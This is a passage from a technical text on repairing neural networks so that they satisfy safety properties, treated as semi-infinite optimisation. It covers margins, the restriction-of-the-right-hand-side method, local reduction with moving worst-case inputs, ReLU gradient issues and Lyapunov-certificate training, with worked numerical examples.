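This can happen because of how the user writes the property. Suppose a network ends in a ReLU and the property requires its output to be at most zero. The output can never be negative, so v is never below zero and no margin is possible. The user can avoid this by placing the condition on the ReLU's input z, which can be negative. The two conditions are equivalent because ReLU(z) ≤ 0 exactly when z ≤ 0.

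When a tightened update has no solution, no network in Θ meets the margin everywhere, but one may still satisfy the original constraints. The tool can halve m, keep its counterexamples and continue. If some network has a worst violation of −0.001, a loop that starts with m = 1 halves it at most ten times, because that network meets the resulting margin. The user does not need to know the value 0.001 in advance. But if no network is strictly safe, the halving may go on forever.

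The loop can succeed even if the margin cannot be achieved everywhere. In the one-weight example, no allowed weight has a worst violation below −0.1, yet the loop with m = 0.2 finds a safe network in four updates. It stops before collecting enough inputs to make the constraints conflict.

In last-layer repair, averaging with a strictly safe network can also remove the small violation that a tolerance leaves. Mutapcic and Boyd describe the method for convex problems. Suppose the loop stops at a network with a worst violation of a, and a known network has a worst violation of −s. Because V is convex, a weighted average of the two networks is safe if the known network has a weight of a/(a + s).

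In the convex example whose best repair is √2, a tolerance of 0.01 stops the loop at θ = 1.4167, where the worst violation is 0.0069. At θ = 0, the worst violation is −2. The weighted average of these two points gives θ = 0 a share of about 0.35% and yields θ = 1.4118, which is safe and has an objective value of 0.346, compared with 0.343 for the best repair. When earlier layers change too, V may not be convex and this average may be unsafe. A tool can still verify several points on the line between the two networks, but each point requires another verifier run.

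### Restriction of the right-hand side

A fixed margin produces a safe network but does not show how close its cost is to the optimum. Because the margin rules out some safe networks, the cost of a global update may no longer be a lower bound on the cost of the best repair. For m = 0.01, the final update in the example costs 0.6493, more than the best repair's 0.64.

Mitsos (2009), in *Global Optimization of semi-infinite Programs via Restriction of the right-hand side*, deals with this by running two loops, one with a margin and one without. The name refers to replacing the zero on the right of v ≤ 0 with −m. The journal paper followed in 2011. In terms of repair, the method works as follows:

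1. Run one round of the ordinary Blankenship–Falk loop. The cost of its weights is a lower bound on the cost of the best repair.
2. Solve a second weight update with its own set of counterexamples and the constraint v ≤ −m.
3. If this second update has no solution, divide m by a fixed factor greater than 1.
4. If it returns an unsafe network, add the worst input to the second set.
5. If it returns a safe network, record it if it is the cheapest so far, and divide m by the same factor.
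6. Stop when the cheapest safe network costs at most a chosen amount more than the lower bound.

The second loop runs like this on the one-weight network, starting with m = 0.2 and halving it:

| Tightened update | m | θ | Safe? | J(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | no | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3333 | no | 0.4444 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1556 | yes | 0.7131 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2222 | no | 0.6049 |
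| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1481 | yes | 0.7257 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.1815 | yes | 0.6700 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.1981 | yes | 0.6430 |

After eight updates and four counterexamples, the loop has found a safe network with an objective value of 0.643. The ordinary loop takes 14 updates to prove that no safe network has a value below 0.633, and only then does the user know that the repair is within 0.01 of the optimum.

Mitsos proves that the method finishes if the functions are continuous and some strictly safe network has an objective value close to that of the best repair. Mitsos and Tsoukalas (2014), in *Global optimization of generalized semi-infinite programs*, give a full proof for a broader class of problems, again without assuming convexity. They show that after finitely many reductions, the margin m is small enough for the strictly safe network to satisfy all the tightened constraints. Every later update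 then has an objective value no higher than that network's, so the first safe one is close enough to optimal. They also show that the loop cannot produce unsafe networks forever at a fixed m, because successive weights would have to stay a minimum distance apart in a bounded set.

The broader class allows the region of inputs to depend on the variables. This could be useful for repairing a controller, since the states it must handle safely may depend on how it steers the system. For this class, Mitsos and Tsoukalas tighten both the safety constraint and the conditions that define the region.

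These guarantees rely on global solvers. Each round involves two weight updates and two searches, all of which may be non-convex, so the method is realistic only for repairs that change few weights or only the last layer. Later work has tried to reduce the number of rounds. *Restriction-Based Algorithms and Kkt-Based Bounding Procedures for Semi-Infinite Programming* describes bounding problems based on first-order optimality conditions, which could give tighter bounds and fewer rounds. Turan and colleagues choose counterexamples that raise the lower bound quickly, but note that their method still needs a separate way to find feasible points.

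If the goal is only a safe network, a repair tool can skip the ordinary loop and stop at the first safe result. Its updates must then satisfy the tightened constraints, but they need not minimise J globally.

### Margins in existing repair tools

The original description of SpecRepair by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues does not include a margin. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in later experiments, through a setting they call the satisfaction constant. The corresponding penalty is proportional to max(0, v + m).

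Their quadratic program for database indexes uses a larger margin of 0.01 to avoid floating-point problems. The margin has little effect on the specification, since v measures an error in a record's position and the limits are 100 and 150. But if a model could be repaired to meet a limit of 100 but not 99.99, the solver would report that the repair was impossible.

The newer methods of Preciado and of Lv and colleagues also require slack, in their case to cover the gaps between grid points.

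The margin may help explain why SpecRepair's loop stopped even with an early-exit search, but it cannot explain why the loop stopped so soon. For a network with thousands of weights, a margin of 0.0001 still allows an enormous number of updates, yet Boetius and colleagues did not see exceedingly high numbers of them. The theorem also requires bounded weights and successful updates, and training guarantees neither.

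The runs are more likely short because gradient training seldom stops exactly at the required value. A training step that removes a violation often overshoots, and similar inputs may become safe at the same time. Recording the largest v over the collected counterexamples after each update would test this explanation. If that value is usually far below −m, the network has a much larger margin on them than the tool requires.

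### Choosing ε and m

A tolerance makes sense when a slightly looser property is acceptable. If a score of 1501 is as harmless as the specified limit of 1500, the user can set ε = 1. Otherwise a margin is better, because it keeps the original property.

The worst violation of a known strictly safe network gives a starting value for m. If it is −s, any margin up to s is achievable. In last-layer repair with a convex J, a margin of m raises the minimum of J by at most m/s times the difference in J between the known network and the best repair without a margin, so a margin of s/100 adds at most 1% of that difference. When earlier layers change, no such simple rule holds, and starting with a large margin and reducing it while the results still improve is safer.

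The margin also has to suit the scale of the outputs. In a classifier, multiplying all the scores by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any answers. Training can therefore meet a fixed margin by scaling up the output weights. This weakens the bound on the number of updates, because L can grow with the scores while m stays fixed, which shortens the minimum step, m/L. A user can guard against this by setting m as a fraction of the typical gap between the two highest scores and limiting the output weights.

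Rounding errors put a lower limit on useful margins. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1500 are about 0.00012 apart, so a margin of 0.0001 on an output of that size could disappear in rounding. The verifier and the training software may also round differently, so without a margin the verifier can return an input at which the training software computes no violation. The update then leaves the weights unchanged, and the verifier returns the same input again.

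Let r be the largest possible error in any computed value of v. Two adjustments keep the guarantee valid:

- The search should treat every input with a computed v above −r as a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, the exact v is at most zero throughout the region.
- The margin should be greater than 3r. The exact v at a new counterexample is above −2r, and after the update it is at most −m + r. The weights must therefore move by more than (m − 3r)/L, and the bound on the number of updates holds with m − 3r in place of m.

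A safe value for r has to cover the combined errors of all the layers, plus any constraint violation the optimisation solver tolerates. Comparing the training software and the verifier on the same inputs gives a rough estimate, but only a verifier that accounts for rounding can prove that r is large enough for the whole region.

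## Following counterexamples as the weights change

On the one-weight network, the worst input moves with every weight update, so each new constraint is soon out of date. Local reduction replaces these fixed constraints with a few constraints whose inputs move with the weights.

### From infinitely many constraints to a few moving ones

At a best repair, v is typically zero at a few inputs and negative everywhere else. If the weights then change slightly, violations can appear only near those inputs, so it is enough to keep track of the peaks (local maxima) of v there. López and Still describe a method that repeats three steps:

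1. At the current weights, find the inputs x₁, ..., xᵣ where v has a peak. Only peaks where v is positive or close to zero matter for the next step.
2. Treat each peak as a function xᵢ(θ) of the weights, and replace the infinitely many constraints with the r constraints v(θ, xᵢ(θ)) ≤ 0.
3. Take a few steps of a Newton-type solver on this finite problem, updating the positions of the peaks along the way.

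The second step makes sense only if each peak has a definite position that changes smoothly. Three conditions at the peak guarantee this:

- *Independent active constraints.* If the peak lies on the boundary of the region, the boundary conditions that hold with equality there have linearly independent gradients. A box always satisfies this.
- *Strict complementarity.* For each of those boundary conditions, v would strictly increase if the input could cross it. A small weight change then cannot detach the peak from the boundary.
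- *Second-order sufficiency.* In every direction that stays on those parts of the boundary, v curves strictly downwards.

Peaks that meet these conditions are isolated, so if every worst input in a compact region meets them, there are only finitely many worst inputs. The implicit function theorem, which says when the solution of an equation varies smoothly with its parameters, then guarantees that the functions xᵢ(θ) exist. Still and three co-authors explain in a 2008 tutorial that, near weights where V is zero, V equals the largest of the values v(θ, xᵢ(θ)). Near such weights, the semi-infinite program is therefore an ordinary smooth problem with r constraints.

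For a peak inside the region, the slope of v in x is zero. Differentiating that equation with respect to θ gives the peak's movement:

dx/dθ = −H⁻¹M,

where H contains the second derivatives of v in x, and M the mixed derivatives in x and θ. Second-order sufficiency makes H invertible.

In his paper on numerical methods, Still treats the weights, the peaks and the Lagrange multipliers as unknowns in one system of equations. He proves that Newton's method converges quadratically on this system from a good enough starting point, so the error after each step is at most proportional to the square of the previous error. A few rounds of an ordinary discretisation method can supply the starting point.

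The proof also requires the r constraints to have linearly independent gradients in θ, and a second-order condition to hold in θ. A ReLU network with only the training loss as J violates the second-order condition, because rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights changes neither the loss nor v. Adding the squared distance from the original weights to J removes this freedom. Network size is also a limit. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, so the matrix of second derivatives in the weights has 177 million entries and takes about 1.4 gigabytes in double precision.

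### The gradient of the worst violation

Let G(θ) = v(θ, x(θ)) be the violation at one moving peak. By the chain rule,

∇G(θ) = ∂v/∂θ + (∂v/∂x)(dx/dθ).

The last term is zero. If the peak is inside the region, ∂v/∂x is zero there. If it is on the boundary, v may still increase towards the outside, but the peak moves only along the boundary, and the slope of v in that direction is zero. One can therefore compute the gradient by holding x fixed and differentiating v with respect to the weights alone.

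The movement does affect the second derivative, which gains the term −MᵀH⁻¹M. Since H is negative definite, this term makes G curve upwards more than the constraint at a fixed input does. In the convex example with v = 2θx − x² − 2, the worst input at the second weight, θ = 1.5, is also 1.5. Here H = −2 and M = 2, so the peak moves at the same rate as θ. Both constraints have slope 3 at this weight, but the fixed one, 3θ − 4.25 ≤ 0, gives θ = 1.4167, while the moving one, θ² − 2 ≤ 0, gives the best repair, √2, in one step.

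This would not have worked as neatly at the first weight, θ = 2. The worst input is then x = 2, the end of the region, where the slope of v is zero, so strict complementarity fails. The peak would stay at x = 2 for a larger θ and move into the interior for a smaller one.

Danskin's theorem justifies the same gradient formula under weaker conditions. The region must be compact and the derivative of v in θ must be jointly continuous in θ and x, but the peaks need not be isolated. The slope of V in a direction d is the largest (∂v/∂θ) · d over all the worst inputs. If there is only one worst input, the gradient of V is ∂v/∂θ at that input.

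Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs chosen to maximise its loss, relies on this result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses it to argue that a step against the gradient at one worst input reduces the worst loss whenever that gradient is nonzero. This holds when the worst input is unique but can fail when several inputs tie. For example, if v = θx with x in [−1, 1], then V = |θ|. At θ = 0 every input ties, and the gradient at x = 1 is 1. A step against this gradient makes θ negative, which increases V because x = −1 becomes the worst input.

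ReLU networks raise a separate problem because their output is not continuously differentiable in the weights. The 2017 paper acknowledges this, and *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) also notes that the theorem's exact assumptions fail for these networks.

### Adding a moving constraint to the basic loop

Seidel and Küfer combine local reduction with the Blankenship–Falk loop. Each round of their method, quADAPT, has three steps:

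1. Find the worst input xₖ at the weights θₖ and add it to S.
2. If the three conditions hold at xₖ, compute how the peak moves and predict its position at other weights as x̄(θ) = xₖ + (dx/dθ)(θ − θₖ).
3. Solve the weight update with the constraints in S and one extra constraint, v(θ, x̄(θ)) ≤ 0. If the peak lies on the boundary, a correction involving its Lagrange multipliers accounts for predictions that leave the region.

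The next round replaces the extra constraint with a new one but keeps all the inputs in S. Those inputs guarantee that any limit of the weights is safe, by the same argument as in the basic loop, and the extra constraint makes the loop faster. A linear prediction of the peak's position has an error proportional to the square of the step in θ. Since v is flat at its peak, the resulting error in the violation is proportional to the fourth power of that step.

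The theorem on quadratic convergence makes several assumptions:

- v and the functions that define the region have three continuous derivatives, and J has two.
- Each update returns a stationary point, and these points converge to some θ\*.
- θ\* is strongly stable, meaning that slightly changing J and v leaves exactly one stationary point nearby, close to the old one.
- Some direction in weight space reduces v at every worst input of θ\*.
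- The three conditions on peaks hold at θ\*, and the worst input there is unique.

Under these assumptions, some constant C exists such that, from some update on,

‖θₖ₊₁ − θ\*‖ ≤ C‖θₖ − θ\*‖².

Seidel and Küfer consider the uniqueness of the worst input the most restrictive assumption. It is a serious restriction for repair because changing many weights can easily leave v at exactly zero at several inputs. If those inputs lie apart, the user can restore uniqueness by dividing the region into parts with one worst input each and treating each part as a separate constraint, but this requires knowing roughly where the worst inputs are.

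Their first test modifies the problem with tangents to a parabola, on which the basic loop bisects forever. In the original problem the prediction is exact and quADAPT would finish after one iteration, so they replaced p with p². The distance to the solution fell from 0.17 to 0.0047 to 0.0000002 in successive updates, whereas bisection about halves it each time. In a second test, finding the largest ellipse inside a triangle, quADAPT took three iterations and 0.74 seconds to come within 0.0001 of the solution, while the basic loop took 14 iterations and 2.06 seconds.

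Both tests are tiny. Local reduction is also not always faster. Arai and Kitahara compared their cutting-plane loop for non-negative curves with MATLAB's solver, which combines local reduction with sequential quadratic programming. The cutting-plane loop was much faster and slightly more accurate. Its weight updates are quadratic programs that a solver can solve quickly and exactly, whereas the local-reduction solver makes several approximations in each step.

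### Which conditions a network meets

For a property given by a single linear inequality on the outputs, the conditions look like this:

| Condition | Smooth activations | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| v is smooth | Yes | No, it has kinks in x and θ |
| Peaks are isolated | Often, unless some input has no effect on v | At corners of the linear pieces, but not on flat faces |
| Strict complementarity | Can fail on the boundary of the region | Can fail on the boundary of the region |
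| Second-order sufficiency | Can hold | Only at corners of the region, where no direction remains to check |

In a ReLU network, an isolated peak must be at a corner of the polytopes on which the network is linear. With n inputs, at least n flat boundaries meet at that corner. Each is either a side of the input region or a place where a neuron switches on or off.

If the peak is a corner of the region and no neuron is switching there, it stays where it is under small weight changes, v is smooth in θ near the current weights, and the usual gradient formula is correct. If a neuron is switching at the peak, changing that neuron's weights moves the peak, and v at the old position has a kink in θ.

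The network with one repairable bias has a peak of the second kind, because two neurons switch at its worst input, x = θ. For θ between 0 and 1, V has slope 1/2. If x stays fixed at that worst input while θ changes, v has slope 3/2 to the left of the starting value of θ and −1/2 to the right.

In code, the result depends on rounding. Common deep-learning software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which happens to give the correct value of 1/2 here. But if the search returns an x slightly below θ, the computed slope is −1/2. Gradient descent then raises θ, which increases the worst violation.

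Flat faces cause a different difficulty. If v is constant over part of the region, for example because every neuron that could change it is off, the worst input has no definite position to follow. As in the example v = θx, a small change in the weights may tilt the flat part and move the worst input to either end.

López and Still cite a theorem that, among all semi-infinite programs with infinitely differentiable functions, those that satisfy the regularity conditions form an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change to J and v can therefore make any such problem regular. This does not guarantee that a repair tool can make the problem regular for a smooth network, because the theorem allows any smooth change, while the tool can only produce functions that its network can compute. For example, if pruning has removed every connection from one input, no change to the remaining weights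 makes v depend on that input, so the peaks are never isolated.

### The exact repair in one update

For a ReLU network, linear algebra can replace the implicit function theorem. Each neuron whose input is zero at the worst point gives an equation in x, and so does each side of the region that passes through the point. These equations determine x if n of them are independent, and solving them with other weights θ gives x(θ).

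In the example, the second update returns θ = 0.7333, and the worst input is 0.7333. One of the two switching neurons has the equation x − θ = 0, and the other gives the same equation with its sign reversed. So x(θ) = θ, and substituting it into v gives

θ/2 − 0.1 ≤ 0.

The weight closest to 1 that satisfies this is θ = 0.2, which is the best repair. An exact search then finds a worst violation of zero, and the loop stops. The basic loop would have returned 0.5556 at this update and continued forever.

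The chain rule also gives the right slope if it includes the movement of x. For inputs above θ, v has slope 3/2 in θ and −1 in x. Since x moves at the same rate as θ, the total is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2. For inputs below θ, the total is also −1/2 + 1 = 1/2.

A safe network satisfies v ≤ 0 at every input in the region, so a moving constraint cannot exclude it as long as x(θ) stays inside the region. A tool can therefore add moving constraints to the ordinary ones without losing the lower bound on J, provided it solves the updates globally. If the formula takes x(θ) outside the region, the tool should move it back to the nearest point of the region.

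The update may become harder to solve. In the example, the moving constraint is linear, but when both weights and biases change, x(θ) is a ratio of polynomials in the weights. In last-layer repair, following the worst input brings no benefit because the neurons' switching points do not move.

### Training that differentiates through the worst input

The closest work trains certificates for controllers, such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system and shows that the system is stable if that number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting point. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using a mixed-integer solver to find the state that most violates the Lyapunov conditions.

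The paper compares two ways of using the result. The first adds the counterexamples to a training set and trains on all of them. The second keeps no training set and takes a gradient step on the worst violation itself:

1. Fix the solver's yes/no variables, which record the neurons that are on.
2. Keep only the linear constraints that hold with equality at the worst state. These determine its position.
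3. Write the worst violation as an explicit formula in the weights, and differentiate it.

On the one-weight network, this procedure gives the correct slope of 1/2 for any θ between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.7333 with a step size of 0.1, it lowers θ by 0.05 at a time and stops after 11 steps at the safe weight 0.1833. That is slightly further from the original weight than necessary, because the method minimises the violation and has no objective J.

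The gradient is well defined only if a tiny weight change alters neither the yes/no variables nor the set of constraints that hold with equality. This condition fails at the original weight, θ = 1, because the worst input lies both at the neurons' switching point and at the end of the region. The slope of V is 1/2 on one side of θ = 1 and −1/2 on the other, so gradient descent may move towards the repair or towards 1.5, where no safe network exists.

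The average times over ten runs were:

| System | Number of states | Adding counterexamples | Gradient of the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| Quadrotor in 2D | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 12 | No result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

According to the paper, the last row reflects overfitting by the first method, which satisfied the conditions at the collected states but caused large violations elsewhere. This is evidence that fixed counterexamples can become inefficient as the number of inputs grows. It is weaker evidence that following the worst input helps, because the methods also differ in training, with one running many training steps between searches and the other running only one.

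Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, chose the gradient method because it performs better on larger systems. They solve for the worst state with a pseudo-inverse, which also works when two neurons supply the same equation, as in the example. When the gradient is not well defined, they use the formula anyway. They halved the training time of the 2021 method, but they attribute the speedup to a network design that satisfies some of the Lyapunov conditions automatically.

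*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) returns to collecting counterexamples instead of differentiating through an exact search. It finds them with gradient ascent, which takes little compute, and trains on all of them before a separate verification step. It also penalises the sum of the absolute weights to make verification easier.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trains networks that predict how to run a power grid and penalises an upper bound on the worst violation, computed with the verification method CROWN. This bound covers the whole region and requires no list of peaks, but its gradient may differ from that of V. On the one-weight network at θ = 0.5556, the common rule for choosing slopes gives an upper bound of 0.9 − θ/2, so lowering the bound requires raising θ, which is the wrong direction. With slope 0 for both neurons, the bound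 is θ/2 − 0.1, which has the correct gradient.

### Smooth activations

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation can make the classical theory apply. In the example, suppose softplus, ln(1 + eᵝᶻ)/β, replaces the two ReLUs that depend on x. A larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU. The worst input is still x = θ, but v is now smooth there and curves downwards, with H = −β/2 and M = β/2. The peak therefore moves at the same rate as θ, and the usual gradient formula gives the correct slope of 1/2.

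The basic loop also becomes faster near the solution. Once the error in θ is well below 2/β, each update reduces it to roughly β/2 times its square. With β = 100, this fast phase begins only when the error is below about 0.02. Until then, the loop behaves much as it does on the ReLU network, because the smoothed kink is narrow compared with the error.

Smoothing also changes the network. With β = 100, the best repair of the smoothed network is θ = 0.2277, but restoring the original ReLUs at this θ gives a worst violation of 0.0139. The user should therefore deploy the smoothed network or repair it with a margin larger than the difference between the two networks' outputs.

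### Finding the peaks and checking the result

A network can have far more peaks than a solver can follow. Two ReLU neurons can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the interval [0, 1]. Each time the output passes through the same function again, the number of peaks doubles, so ten such layers, with 20 neurons in all, produce 512 peaks of equal height. Trained networks are probably less extreme, but the number of relevant peaks is not known in advance.

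Most verifiers return a single counterexample, but local reduction needs every peak that could soon become a violation. To find these peaks, a branch-and-bound search can keep every box whose upper bound is above some level −κ, instead of discarding those that cannot beat the largest violation so far. Gradient ascent from the remaining boxes then finds candidate peaks. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* points out that mixed-integer solvers already produce a list of counterexamples during the search. However, this list may omit peaks that are still slightly below zero.

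Missing a peak is less serious if the tool still runs the basic loop around the local method. The next global search finds any violation at the missed peak and adds it to S, though this takes another round. Without that search, the tool could return an unsafe network, since a peak it never followed may have risen above zero. Still and his co-authors point out that this risk remains even if the user wants only a stationary point in the weights.

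If a solver starts too far from a repair, the reduced problem can also be infeasible even though a repair exists. On the one-weight network at θ = 1.2, the worst input is x = 1, the end of the region. All three conditions hold there, and the local constraint is 0.9 − θ/2 ≤ 0. This requires θ ≥ 1.8, but θ cannot exceed 1.5, so a Newton-type solver would find the problem infeasible. However, the formula describes v(θ, 1) only for θ ≥ 1. For θ below 1, the actual constraint at x = 1 allows every weight from 0 to 0.7333, including the best repair. A tool should therefore return to the basic loop when the reduced problem is infeasible, and report that no repair exists only if the original constraints in S conflict.
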